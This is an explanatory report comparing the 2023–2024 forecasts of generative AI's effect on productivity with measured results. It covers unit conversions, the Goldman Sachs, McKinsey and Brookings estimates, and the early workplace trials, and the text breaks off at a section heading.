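# Generative AI and productivity: the forecasts of 2023 and 2024 against the measured effects to 2026

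## What productivity forecasts measure and how to compare them

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images and other material in response to instructions. It reached a mass public when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Banks, consultancies and academic economists soon began to publish forecasts of how much the technology would raise productivity, and their answers differed by a factor of ten or more. They differed partly because forecasters disagreed about what AI can do and how fast firms will adopt it, and partly because they used different units. Some forecasts give a yearly rate, and others give a ten-year total. Some measure output per hour, while others use a measure that leaves out the contribution of extra machinery. Readers can convert between these units using compound interest and one division.

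### Output per hour and total factor productivity

Labor productivity is output per hour worked, with output adjusted for inflation. If an accounting firm completes 1,000 tax returns in 500 hours one year and 1,100 in 500 hours the next, its labor productivity has risen 10%, from 2 returns an hour to 2.2. This figure doesn't show why productivity rose. The accountants may have better software, more experience or just more computers, and *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook of methods, allows for all of these as possible causes.

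Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to labor and capital combined. Statisticians take the growth of output and subtract the part that more inputs explain:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labor's share × labor growth)

An input's share is the fraction of the value of output that goes to paying for it. Suppose output grows 3%, capital 4% and hours 1%, with shares of 0.4 for capital and 0.6 for labor. Capital accounts for 1.6 points of the growth and labor for 0.6, which leaves 0.8 points for TFP growth. Labor productivity rises about 2%. TFP is a residual, so it includes the effects of new technology, better management, economies of scale and anything the statisticians failed to measure.

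Labor productivity and total factor productivity (TFP) can move in opposite directions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private business sector*, a table of annual figures from March 2021, shows that labor productivity rose 2.5% in the pandemic year of 2020 while TFP fell 1.7%. Output fell 4.1% that year, but firms cut hours even faster, so output per hour rose. TFP also counts capital, and firms kept their buildings and machines even though many were underused.

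Forecasts also differ in how much of the economy they cover. The usual US labor productivity series covers nonfarm business, which made up about 76% of GDP in 2025, so a 1% gain confined to nonfarm business raises GDP by about 0.76%. The series excludes government, households and nonprofit institutions because statisticians estimate their output mainly from what their workers earn, a method that shows little productivity growth regardless of the actual change. GDP also depends on hours worked. If AI raised output per hour by 10% and people worked 3% fewer hours, GDP would rise by only 6.7%.

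### Levels and yearly rates

A level effect is a one-off rise in output, while a growth effect is a faster yearly rate of increase. Over a single decade they can be impossible to tell apart. For example, an economy might produce $100 an hour and be set to grow 1.5% a year without AI. If AI raises the level of output by 5% at some point in the next ten years, output per hour reaches about $122 by the end of the decade. It reaches about the same figure if AI instead raises the growth rate to 2%. By year thirty, output per hour is $164 with the level effect and $181 with the growth effect, and the gap keeps widening. This is why the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity* (2025), a chapter by a US expert committee, puts more weight in the long run on the rate of change than on the level.

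A ten-year total turns into a yearly rate by compound interest, the same method the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US GDP, uses for average annual growth:

yearly rate = (1 + ten-year total)^(1/10) − 1

Two of the best-known forecasts use different units, one an annual gain and the other a ten-year total, so they need to be converted before they are compared. Goldman Sachs in 2023 put the gain at about 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years, which compounds to about 16%. The economist Daron Acemoglu in 2024 put it at no more than 0.66% over the whole ten years, which is under 0.07 points a year. The Goldman Sachs forecast is therefore more than twenty times as large, although the unconverted figures, 1.5 and 0.66, differ only by a factor of about two.

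Percentage points also need to be distinguished from percent changes. Adding 1.5 percentage points to growth of 1.5% doubles it to 3%, while raising the same growth rate by 1.5 percent takes it only to about 1.52%.

### From a TFP gain to a labor productivity gain

Goldman Sachs's figure is for labor productivity and Acemoglu's is for TFP, so one more conversion remains. It starts from an identity in the handbook of the Bureau of Labor Statistics:

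labor productivity growth = TFP growth + (capital's share × growth in capital per hour) + (labor's share × growth in labor composition)

If AI raises TFP by 1% and labor composition (the skills and experience of the workforce) stays fixed, output per hour rises 1% at once. Each machine and building also earns more, so firms have a reason to buy more of them. If they add 1% to capital per hour, output per hour rises by a further 0.4%, because capital's share of income is about 0.4. That justifies another 0.4% of capital, which adds 0.16% to output per hour, and so on. The series 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + … sums to 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Once capital has grown in proportion to output, the gain in labor productivity is therefore the TFP gain divided by labor's share.

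Converted this way, Acemoglu's 0.66% becomes about 1.1%, or 0.11 percentage points a year. Goldman Sachs's forecast is then about fourteen times as large as Acemoglu's, down from more than twenty times, and most of the remaining gap reflects disagreement about AI.

The division is accurate only to the extent that capital keeps pace with output. It fits the historical record fairly well. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), TFP in private nonfarm business grew 0.9% a year from 1987 to 2025, and better labor composition contributed another 0.3 percentage points. Dividing the sum, 1.2%, by 0.6 gives 2.0%, which matches the recorded annual growth of labor productivity. The exact match owes a little to luck, because capital grew somewhat faster than output over those years.

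Labor's share is uncertain. The contributions in that release imply a share of roughly 0.64 over the whole period. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), which defines the share as employee compensation as a percentage of output, puts it at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Depending on which share is used, a 1% TFP gain would raise labor productivity by about 1.6% to 1.9%. The adjustment also takes time, because firms have to finance, order and install the extra capital. A forecaster who divides a TFP gain expected next year by labor's share is assuming that firms complete the whole adjustment immediately.

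### The baseline and the US record before 2023

Every forecast of AI's effect on productivity is a difference from a baseline, the path productivity would have followed without generative AI. If output per hour grows 2% in a year when it would otherwise have grown 1.5%, AI has added 0.5 percentage points. The 1.5% can't be observed, so forecasters usually base it on past growth, and there are several past growth rates they could use.

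| Private nonfarm business, average yearly growth | Labor productivity | of which more capital per hour | of which labor composition | of which TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2% | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7% | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

These figures are from the same TFP release of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and the last row doesn't add up exactly because of rounding. Economists often say that labor productivity grew about 3% a year in the late 1990s and about 1.5% after 2005. The official data support this, though the boom is hard to see in the table because it is averaged with the slow years before it. In the March 2021 annual figures, labor productivity in private business grew an average of 3.0% a year from 1996 to 2000 and 1.4% from 2006 to 2019. It also grew only about 1.5% a year from 1988 to 1995, so the fast growth from 1996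 to 2005 was the exception over these three decades.

The pandemic years are a poor guide to productivity trends. In a 2026 essay, the University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson describes a large rise and fall in measured productivity during those years, and attributes most of it to changes in who was working and how intensively firms used their capacity.

The boom that came with personal computers and the internet raised annual productivity growth from about 1.5% to about 3% for roughly ten years. A forecast that generative AI will add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth for a decade therefore implies a boom of about the same size.

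Whether productivity growth has accelerated also depends on the baseline. Labor productivity has grown 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' November 2026 figures. That is 0.7 points faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle, and Syverson calculates that an acceleration of that size would leave GDP per person 7% higher if it lasted ten years. But it is no faster than the average since 1947, which is also 2.2%.

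A baseline drawn from past growth already includes some technical progress. Suppose ordinary improvements in office software would have added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and generative AI replaces those improvements and adds 0.5 points. The net effect of AI is 0.3 points, so adding the full 0.5 to the old trend counts 0.2 points twice.

News reports also use the annualized quarterly rate, which the Bureau of Economic Analysis describes as the change that would result if one quarter's growth continued for four. A rise of 0.9% in a quarter becomes about 3.6% at an annual rate, and any one-off distortion in that quarter is magnified too. In *Q3 2025*, the economist Martin Fleming discusses the third quarter of 2025, when US labor productivity grew at an annualized 4.9%, by the first estimate, but was only 1.9% higher than a year before. In the first half of the year,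 importers had rushed goods into the country ahead of new tariffs, which distorted the GDP figures. For judging a ten-year forecast, the change from the same quarter a year earlier is a better guide than the annualized rate, and an average over several years is better still.

### Building data centers and producing more per hour

GDP counts what a country produces in a given period, including equipment and buildings that will be useful only later. A new data center, which houses the computers that run AI models, therefore adds to GDP while it is being built, even if nobody has become more productive.

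Suppose people in an economy work 1,000 hours and produce $100 an hour, for a total of $100,000. A technology company then orders a data center, and previously idle builders work 20 hours on it, also producing $100 an hour. Output rises 2%, to $102,000, but hours also rise 2%, so output per hour is still $100. If the builders leave other sites to do the work, total output doesn't change either, and the country gets a data center instead of, for example, a warehouse.

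Imports further weaken the link between spending and GDP. As Fleming points out, GDP measures domestic production, not sales. If a data center costs $10 billion and $6 billion of that pays for imported chips, the $6 billion is added to GDP as investment and subtracted as imports, leaving a direct contribution of $4 billion.

AI investment can sometimes raise measured productivity. If it shifts work toward industries with unusually high output per hour, the national average rises even if no industry has improved. A surge in orders can also raise productivity for a while by keeping existing staff and machines busier.

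The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats capital goods as bought in one period and providing services over many. Once the data center is running, its services count as capital input, and more capital per hour worked raises labor productivity. TFP rises only if output grows by more than the additional inputs explain. A data center without customers would raise GDP during construction but then lower measured TFP, because it would add capital input without adding output.

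A report that AI accounts for a large part of a year's GDP growth may be correct without showing whether accountants, programmers or nurses get more done in an hour. Syverson writes that investment in AI infrastructure was clearly visible in the national investment statistics by 2025, but he considers AI's effect on economy-wide productivity still uncertain.

### Eventual size, date of arrival and effect so far

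In arguments about AI and productivity, people often confuse how large the gain will eventually be with when it will come and how much of it has come already. If generative AI eventually raises output per hour by 10%, and the gain arrives evenly over ten years, it adds almost 1 percentage point a year to productivity growth. Spread over thirty years, the same gain adds about 0.3 points a year. Two economists who agree on the eventual gain may therefore publish yearly figures that differ by a factor of three.

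The starting date matters as much as the duration. A ten-year forecast can start at publication or when most firms are using the technology, and the second kind has no definite dates until someone says when that will be. Forecasts of 3% by 2030 and 15% by 2045 can both turn out right because they end at different dates.

The effect so far is the only one of these quantities that can be measured, and how well it tests a forecast depends on the forecast's time horizon. Suppose AI had raised output per hour by 0.5% by the end of 2026. That would be strong evidence against a forecast of 10% by 2028, but little evidence against a forecast of 10% by 2045, because firms usually take up a new technology slowly at first.

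Even the effect so far is hard to see in national data if it is small. In November 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its figures for labor productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 by 0.2 points each. Acemoglu's estimate, converted to labor productivity, is 0.11 points a year, and routine revisions would hide a gain of that size. Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points, sustained for several years, would be very hard to miss.

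## The forecasts of 2023 from banks, consultancies and economists

Goldman Sachs published its forecast in March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT. Three economists published an essay for the Brookings Institution in May, and the consultancy McKinsey published a report in June. Hardly anyone had yet measured the effects of generative AI at work, so the forecasters relied on job descriptions, lists of business uses, older kinds of AI, and the history of electricity and computers. The forecasts also defined their time periods differently. Goldman's best-known figure covers a decade with no fixed starting date, and when the bank added dates later that year, its numbers became much smaller.

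### From job tasks to 1.5 points a year

To make an exposure-based forecast, forecasters break jobs into tasks and judge which ones AI could do. They add up those tasks, usually weighted by employment or pay, to estimate the share of all work that AI could do, then combine that share with an estimate of how much AI raises output. Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues used this method in the Goldman Sachs report of 26 March 2023, *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*.

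The two economists took their tasks from O*NET, a US government database that describes more than 900 occupations. O*NET sorts work into 39 general activities, and they judged that generative AI could automate tasks in 13 of them, including processing information, scheduling and office administration. It also grades the difficulty of tasks from 1 to 7. They assumed that AI could do tasks up to grade 4, such as completing tax forms for a small business, but not a grade 6 task, such as running employee benefits for a large computer sales firm. They also assumed that AI couldn't automate jobs that people do largely outdoors or with their hands.

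On these assumptions, about two-thirds of US occupations had some exposure to AI. In most of those, AI could replace between a quarter and a half of the workload. Across all jobs, exposed or not, it could replace a quarter of the work. The share was 46% in office and administrative support and 44% in legal work, but only 6% in construction.

That quarter is a measure of exposure, and estimating productivity gains from it requires further assumptions. If AI did a quarter of all work at no cost and people used the freed time just as productively, output per hour would rise by a third (1 divided by 0.75 is about 1.33). Goldman's forecast of 1.5 points a year comes to about 16% over ten years, roughly half that increase.

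To get there, the economists first divided up the workforce. They assumed for illustration that AI would replace jobs in which at least half the weighted tasks were exposed, and would assist workers in jobs with 10% to 49% exposure. This put 7% of US employment in the first group and 63% in the second, with the remaining 30% unaffected. They then added up three effects on productivity:

- Firms save the labor of the 7% whose jobs AI replaces.
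- Workers who keep partly exposed jobs produce more.
- Most displaced workers find new jobs, which the economists assumed would be slightly less productive than the old ones.

The second effect is the largest. When the economists assumed no displacement, the total fell only from 1.5 points to about 1.2. They took the size of the second effect from five studies of firms that had adopted AI, in which adoption raised yearly growth in output per worker by 1.7 to 6.8 points, with a median of 2.6.

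Those studies are a weak basis for a forecast about generative AI. All five date from 2019 to 2022, so they cover earlier kinds of AI, and firms that adopted early may have been growing faster for other reasons. Hatzius and colleagues acknowledged that differences in capability made the results hard to extrapolate. They also cited the booms from the electric motor and the personal computer, after the start of which US labor productivity growth rose by around 1.5 percentage points for ten years. This is strikingly close to their own estimate, but it is based on only two booms.

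The forecast depended heavily on what AI would be able to do. If AI could manage only easy tasks, such as skimming a short article for the main point, the gain fell to 0.3 points a year. If it could handle grade 6 tasks, such as analyzing the cost of medical care at every US hospital, the gain rose to 2.9 points. Assuming that AI displaced many more workers raised the gain to 2.4 points, while spreading adoption over 20 or 30 years cut it to about a half or a third of the original forecast.

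Goldman's economists considered these results too uncertain to include in the bank's baseline economic forecasts. That qualification is easy to miss when the 1.5-point figure is quoted alone.

### How the 7% fits with the yearly figure

The March report also estimated that generative AI could eventually raise annual global GDP by 7%, or almost $7 trillion. The 7% is a total increase in the level of GDP, not a yearly growth rate.

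The economists extended the US analysis to other countries by adjusting for each country's mix of industries and assuming that AI would have no effect on farming in emerging economies. They estimated that AI could automate 18% of the world's work and add 1.4 points a year to global productivity growth over ten years. That increase compounds to about 15%, about twice the 7% in the same report, and the economists didn't explain the difference.

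Goldman later said that the 7% gain was the direct effect of adoption, in a statement quoted by Kamel (2023) in *Generative AI set to boost global labour productivity in next decade*. The gain would be closer to 13% if very few workers permanently lost their place in the workforce and the capital stock grew in line with labor productivity. The 7% figure therefore applies if some displaced workers never return to work and firms haven't bought all the extra equipment and buildings that more productive workers could use.

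A simple calculation gives a similar answer. If AI makes labor 13% more effective and capital doesn't grow, output rises by only about 8%, because labor accounts for roughly 60% of the value of output. A small permanent loss of employment would reduce the gain to 7%.

Cabral (2023) reported in *Generative AI's economic contribution likely to rise, Goldman Sachs says* that by October 2023 the bank had raised its range from 7–13% to 10–15%. The new range assumed full re-employment and matching growth in capital, and its upper end equals 1.4 points a year over a decade. The yearly figures are the right ones to compare with other forecasts of labor productivity, because the 7% makes Goldman look about half as optimistic as it was.

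### When the gains would start

Goldman's ten-year forecast period would begin when about half of businesses had adopted generative AI. The productivity booms from the electric motor and the personal computer both started at about that level of adoption, roughly 20 years after the invention. The same lag after ChatGPT would put the start in 2042. Goldman's economists didn't commit to such a date, and they thought software that responds to ordinary language might spread faster than earlier technologies.

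BNN Bloomberg's *Goldman says AI will spur US productivity jump, global growth* attached this condition to the 7% figure for the world but not to the US figure, which it gave as 1.5 points a year "over a decade". A reader could reasonably have concluded that the US gains were about to begin.

In October, Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would have a measurable effect on US GDP from 2027 and add 0.4 percentage points to annual US growth by 2034. It expected a boost of 0.3 points on average in other developed economies and 0.2 in the more advanced emerging ones. According to Cabral, the US boost would be no more than 0.1 points before 2027, and other countries would wait until at least 2028 for theirs. The bank meant to use these numbers in its own forecasts, unlike the March figure. investingLive's *Goldman Sachs plan to raise 10 year growth forecasts* (2023) quotes the bank's plan to raise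 those forecasts, including a 0.4-point increase for the US.

Goldman Sachs' *AI investment forecast to approach $200 billion globally by 2025*, an article on the bank's research from the summer of 2023, based its dates for AI's economic effects on how quickly firms would adopt the technology. In a 2021 survey, only 4% of US firms reported using AI in their business processes. Fewer than a quarter of chief executives expected generative AI to affect their company or reduce its need for labor within one to three years, but a large majority expected to have adopted it within three to ten. The bank's economists combined these answers with the rule that gains appear once half of firms have adopted a technology, and concluded that AI would begin to have a meaningful effect on the US economy between 2025 and 2030. They expected the effect to come later in other countries because the US had usually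 adopted major technologies first.

Neither survey was a very good guide. The 4% figure predated ChatGPT and covered all kinds of AI, and the executives were guessing about their own future decisions. But the economists at least tied their forecast to something observable, so later data on adoption could be used to check whether it was on course.

Goldman Sachs added 0.4 points instead of 1.5 partly because it expected slow adoption, but it also gave two other reasons. First, investment in information technology had driven much of past productivity growth, so the bank's existing forecasts already allowed for some of AI's effect, and adding the full 1.5 points would have counted that part twice. Second, underlying growth might slow. The bank cited research suggesting that TFP rises by a roughly constant amount each year, which makes its percentage growth decline. An index that gains 1 a year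 grows 1% at 100 but only 0.8% at 125. Part of AI's effect might therefore only offset a slowdown that would have happened anyway.

Briggs (2023) presented the same argument in *The Economic Potential of Generative AI*, a set of slides from November. After introducing generative AI and its likely effects on jobs, the slides describe "significant upside" to global GDP. They then consider the slowing trend, double counting and delay, and arrive at "moderate upside" to potential growth.

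If the US boost that Goldman forecast rose in equal steps from 0.1 points in 2027 to 0.4 points in 2034, GDP would end up about 2% higher than without AI. Ten full years at 1.5 points, the bank's headline forecast, would make it 16% higher. By that measure, the forecast for 2027 to 2034 was closer to Acemoglu's 2024 reply, equivalent to about 1.1% over ten years, than to the headline. It allowed for much larger gains after 2034, because the boost would still have been growing.

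Goldman Sachs' economists expected spending on AI to rise before productivity did. They thought AI investment in the US could approach $100 billion by 2025, but expected only a modest effect on GDP because investment was starting from a small base. They were still cautious about productivity a year later. In the bank's *AI is showing very positive signs of boosting GDP*, Briggs called the early signals "very, very positive" but expected no big effect until more firms used AI in regular production.

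### Adding up business uses

To make a use-case forecast, a forecaster lists ways companies might use a technology, estimates what each would be worth if firms adopted it fully, and adds up the values. The best-known number in McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI*, $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year, is such a sum.

The consultants identified 63 uses in 16 business functions. One was writing personalized marketing emails, which could cut production costs and raise revenue if the emails worked better. Customer operations, marketing and sales, software engineering, and research and development accounted for about three-quarters of the total estimated value. By industry, banking could gain $200 billion to $340 billion a year, and retail and consumer goods $400 billion to $660 billion.

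World GDP was around $100 trillion at the time, as Goldman's figures imply, so McKinsey's estimate for the 63 uses was equal to roughly 2.6% to 4.4% of it. The estimate isn't a forecast of GDP. If a retailer's better emails win customers from a competitor, the retailer's revenue rises but the country may produce no more than before. The estimate also has no date, because it assumes full adoption. McKinsey estimated that the total would roughly double if it included generative AI built into the software that people use for other tasks.

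McKinsey reached its larger figure by a second method, which resembles Goldman's. It examined more than 2,100 work activities in about 850 occupations and estimated when generative AI could perform each one. After subtracting the savings already counted in the 63 uses, it arrived at a combined total of $6.1 trillion to $7.9 trillion a year, or 6% to 8% of world GDP. Goldman's 7% is in the middle of that range, though the two firms measured somewhat different things.

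An exposure estimate covers the whole economy and can't exceed all the work that people do, but it misses new products because it starts from existing jobs. A use-case estimate can include better products and higher sales, but the list of use cases has no limit, and it is hard to tell new output from sales that one firm takes from another.

McKinsey forecast that generative AI would add 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year to global productivity growth from 2023 to 2040, or about 2% to 11% in total. This forecast received less attention than McKinsey's estimate in trillions of dollars. McKinsey based the forecast on its analysis of work activities and on scenarios for how long firms would take to turn a capability into a working product, when that product would become cheaper than human labor, and how quickly it would spread. In these scenarios, the automated share of the time people spent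 on work activities in 2023 reaches half at some point between 2030 and 2060, with a midpoint of 2045.

The same report gives much larger numbers for automation as a whole. Generative AI and all other technologies together could add 0.5 to 3.4 points a year, and could in theory automate 60% to 70% of the hours that employees work. People often quote these figures as if they described generative AI. This makes McKinsey's top forecast look more than twice as high as Goldman's headline forecast, when its highest figure for generative AI alone is less than half of Goldman's.

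In both sets of figures, McKinsey assumes that workers whose tasks disappear move to other activities at least as productive as their work in 2022. Goldman assumes that displaced workers move to slightly less productive jobs, so this difference can't explain why McKinsey's forecast is lower. Much of the gap comes from timing. McKinsey's forecast starts in 2023, when few firms had adopted the technology, whereas Goldman's decade starts with half of businesses already using it. Spread over McKinsey's seventeen years, Goldman's global gain of 15% would be about 0.8 percentage points a year, not far above McKinsey's upper figure of 0.6.

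### A higher level and faster innovation

Goldman and McKinsey both looked at how AI would change the work that people already do. In the Brookings essay *Machines of mind*, Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) added a second effect. Knowledge workers also invent things and introduce new methods, so AI that helps them might make productivity grow faster for as long as it keeps helping.

They calculated the first effect, a higher level of output, with Hulten's theorem. According to this result, a small productivity gain in one activity raises productivity in the whole economy by the gain times the activity's share of the economy. The economists supposed that generative AI would make cognitive workers 30% more productive over a decade or two and that cognitive work made up 60% of the economy:

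0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18, or 18%

Both inputs were round numbers for illustration. The 30% was about twice the average gain in the main workplace study the economists cited, in which call center workers became 14% more productive. The 60% is also hard to interpret. The economists described it as cognitive tasks' share of all value added, measured by wages, but all wages together come to only about 60% of value added, so cognitive tasks could reach that share only if physical work earned nothing.

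If cognitive work instead makes up 60% of wages, it is about 36% of the economy, and Hulten's theorem gives a TFP gain of about 11%. Dividing by labor's share of 0.6, to allow for the extra capital that firms would eventually install, brings the gain back to 18%. The 18% figure is therefore defensible as a long-run gain in labor productivity but too high as a gain in TFP.

To illustrate the second effect, the economists imagined an economy whose productivity grows 2% a year. If AI made the people responsible for that growth 20% more productive, growth would rise to 2.4%. Few people would notice the difference in a single year, but after a decade the economy would be about 4% larger than otherwise (the essay gives 5%), and the gap would keep growing.

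A chart in the essay combines the two effects over 20 years. In the baseline, productivity grows by 1.5% a year, as projected by the US Congressional Budget Office, and output ends up about a third higher. Adding the 18% level effect during the first ten years makes it almost 60% higher. If faster innovation also adds a percentage point of growth every year, output nearly doubles.

The essay's own reasoning supports less than half of the extra percentage point in its chart. By the rule in the example, raising growth from 1.5% to 2.5% would require AI to make the people behind innovation about 67% more productive. The 30% assumed for the level effect would add only 0.45 points, leaving output about 74% higher after 20 years, which is still a very large gain. Faster innovation might well turn out to be the more important effect, as Baily and colleagues believed, but in 2023 they had no measurement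 of its size.

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), a comparison of published forecasts, lists the essay as predicting 2.8 percentage points of extra growth a year. This is the sum of 1.8 points for the level effect and 1 point for innovation, so it applies only to the first ten years. The average over the chart's full 20 years is about 1.8 points.

The essay gives no starting year for these effects. Baily and colleagues expected delays while firms trained staff and reorganized, but they thought AI might spread faster than earlier technologies because most workers already had the computers and internet access needed to use it. They also warned that official statistics could miss some of the gains, because statisticians sometimes estimate the output of office work from hours worked.

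In *AI and the Economy*, a set of slides from September, Korinek (2023) expected existing models to raise the productivity of cognitive workers by more than 10%, and said that the next generation would be more powerful. If cognitive work accounts for 60% of output, a 10% gain would raise total output by 6%, a third of the increase in the essay's illustration. The rest would have to come from better AI or from people learning to use it better.

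Baily and colleagues also judged Goldman's 7% to be reasonable. Cunningham notes that in 2024, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, assumed a gain of 1.5 points a year in a model of AI's effects, citing both Goldman and the Brookings essay. Because forecasters had begun to build on one another's numbers, several publications giving the same number aren't necessarily independent evidence for it.

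### Sceptics without a number

Some people doubted in 2023 that the gains would be large, but they rarely expressed their doubts as a forecast. Cunningham's comparison includes three forecasts from that year, by Goldman, Brookings and McKinsey, and the lowest figure among them is 0.1 points, at the bottom of McKinsey's range. Goldman's most pessimistic scenario in March, in which AI could manage only easy tasks, still added 0.3 points a year.

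The most developed pessimistic account came from one of the Brookings authors, writing in the International Monetary Fund's magazine in December 2023. Brynjolfsson (2023) described a possible future of low productivity growth, greater inequality and more concentrated industries, and called the path to it "the one of least resistance". One obstacle to faster productivity growth was that an impressive demonstration can be very far from a reliable product, as the developers of self-driving cars had discovered. Another was legal, since nobody knew how courts would treat models trained on millions of items that might include protected work.

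Brynjolfsson's scenario gave no growth rate or date, so it is compatible with almost any weak result. But it includes a possibility that the other forecasts largely leave out, that AI can do a task most of the time and still be too unreliable for a firm to reorganize its work around it. Goldman's economists varied the difficulty of the tasks that AI could do, and McKinsey's varied the speed of adoption.

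The table shows what each forecast measured and what it assumed. "Points" are percentage points of annual growth.

| Forecast | Method | Quantity | Horizon | Start date | AI capability assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatzius and colleagues, March | Task exposure, studies of earlier AI, two past booms | US labor productivity: +1.5 points a year (scenarios from 0.3 to 2.9) | 10 years | When about half of businesses have adopted | Tasks up to grade 4 of 7 |
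| Goldman Sachs, October | The March estimate, with an adoption timetable and a lower net effect | US GDP growth: +0.4 points by 2034 | To 2034 | 2027 | Easier but time-consuming tasks |
| McKinsey, June: business uses | Sum over 63 use cases | $2.6–4.4 trillion a year worldwide | None; assumes full adoption | None | Capabilities of 2023 |
| McKinsey, June: productivity | Work activities and adoption scenarios | World productivity: +0.1 to 0.6 points a year | 17 years, to 2040 | 2023 | Improving over time |
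| Baily and colleagues, May: level only | Hulten's theorem with illustrative inputs | Productivity and output: +18% | 10 years in the chart | None | Enough to make cognitive workers 30% more productive |
| Baily and colleagues, May: level and innovation | As above, plus 1 point a year from innovation | Output nearly doubles, against a rise of a third without AI | 20 years | None | As above, plus a large boost to innovation |
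| Brynjolfsson, December | Pessimistic scenario | Low productivity growth, no figure | None | None | Impressive demonstrations that are hard to turn into reliable products |

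## The first workplace experiments in 2023

Goldman Sachs's economists had to infer generative AI's gains from firms' experience with older kinds of AI. Four studies released between February and September 2023 gave later forecasters direct measurements. They covered freelance programmers, office professionals, customer-support agents and management consultants. Output per hour rose by about 15% in the study with the smallest gain and more than doubled in the one with the largest. On one task, AI made people's answers worse. Some of the data predated ChatGPT. The customer-support firm introduced its AI tool mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, and the programmers did their task in May and June 2022.

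### Two trials on short tasks

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment with 444 college-educated professionals recruited online, including managers, marketers, data analysts and grant writers. Each did two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email, which were meant to take 20 to 30 minutes. Between the tasks, Noy and Zhang told a randomly chosen half to sign up for ChatGPT and said they could use it on the second task. The other half signed up for an editor used to typeset documents, so that both groups had a similar interruption.

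On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average and the group offered ChatGPT took 17, or 37% less. Experienced professionals in the same occupations graded the work from 1 to 7 without knowing which group it came from. The average grade was about 4.5 for the group offered ChatGPT and 3.8 for the control group. Because the groups were assigned at random, other differences between them are unlikely to explain gaps this large. The trial probably understates the effect of using ChatGPT, since about a fifth of the people offered it didn't use it and 10% to 20% of the control group did.

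In a later version, with 453 people, Noy and Zhang reported a 40% fall in time taken and an 18% rise in quality. The time saving is easier to use in a forecast, because a percentage change in grades depends on where the scale starts. If the graders had used a scale of 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, the same improvement would have been more than a quarter instead of about a fifth.

Most participants handed in ChatGPT's text with little or no editing, and their grades were no higher than those of raw ChatGPT output. In effect, the trial measured how much time people save when they can hand over almost an entire task. Participants could do this because the instructions were short and complete, and the tasks required neither precise facts nor knowledge of a particular company. For these reasons, Noy and Zhang expected smaller gains in real jobs. Two weeks later, a third of the ChatGPT group said they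 had used it at work in the past week. Some of the others said it lacked enough information about their customers or products.

A trial of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer works, found a larger effect on a narrower task. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*) hired 95 freelance programmers and gave 45 of them, chosen at random, access to Copilot. All 95 had to write a simple version of a web server, the program that answers a browser's request for a page. Their version only had to turn one piece of text into another, without handling network traffic. The researchers timed each person until the code passed 12 automatic tests, and paid between $20 and $160, with more for finishing faster.

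Programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161, a reduction of 55.8%. This estimate is imprecise, because only 35 people in each group finished, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 89%. The researchers did not assess the quality of the code beyond the 12 tests. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming that covers studies up to 2026, reports that every later study that extended the trial to a broader group of programmers found a smaller effect.

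Both trials are good evidence about the tasks the researchers chose, but a job contains many other tasks. Suppose a quarter of a programmer's week consists of work like writing the web server, and Copilot cuts the time for that work by 55.8%. The whole week's work then takes only 14% less time, and the saving is smaller if checking the code takes longer than before.

### A rollout in one firm

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents doing their ordinary jobs. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions by chat for a company that sells software to small American businesses. The AI tool suggested replies, which agents could edit or ignore. Its developers built it on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and trained it further on customer-support chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. The main outcome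 was the number of issues an agent resolved per hour, which is close to the official definition of labor productivity.

Managers decided who would get the tool and when, so this wasn't a randomized trial. Eventually 1,636 agents had access. Only two people gave the training, so members of the same team often started at different times. The economists used these different start dates to compare each agent's change in performance after getting the tool with the change over the same months among agents who didn't have it. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of lasting differences between agents, such as skill. The estimate can still be wrong if managers picked agents who were about to improve anyway.

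Agents with the tool resolved 2.5 issues an hour, almost 50% more than the 1.7 resolved by agents who never got it. Part of that gap existed before the tool arrived, when the agents who later got it were already resolving 2.0 an hour. After adjusting for the month, the individual agent and the agent's time in the job, the economists attributed 0.30 issues an hour to the tool, a gain of 15.2%. Agents finished each chat 8.5% faster and also handled more chats at once. The share of issues resolved and customer satisfaction barely changed.

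To check whether the managers' choices had inflated the result, the economists repeated the analysis using the date the tool first reached an agent's team instead of the date the agent got it. The effect on speed was about the same, and the effect on issues resolved was larger. A small randomized pilot that the company had run with about 50 workers also gave similar results. However, the economists did not know which agents were in its control group, so they had to use all the other agents without the tool as the comparison. The pilot therefore adds little to the main analysis.

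The 15% gain is a better guide to a whole job than the time savings in the two trials, because it includes chats in which the tool was no help. It is still an estimate for one job in one firm, and the job suits AI unusually well because customers often ask similar questions and the company records every conversation. The 15% is also a gain in labor productivity, which leaves out what the company paid for the tool, so the gain in TFP would be smaller.

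### The same tool on suitable and unsuitable tasks

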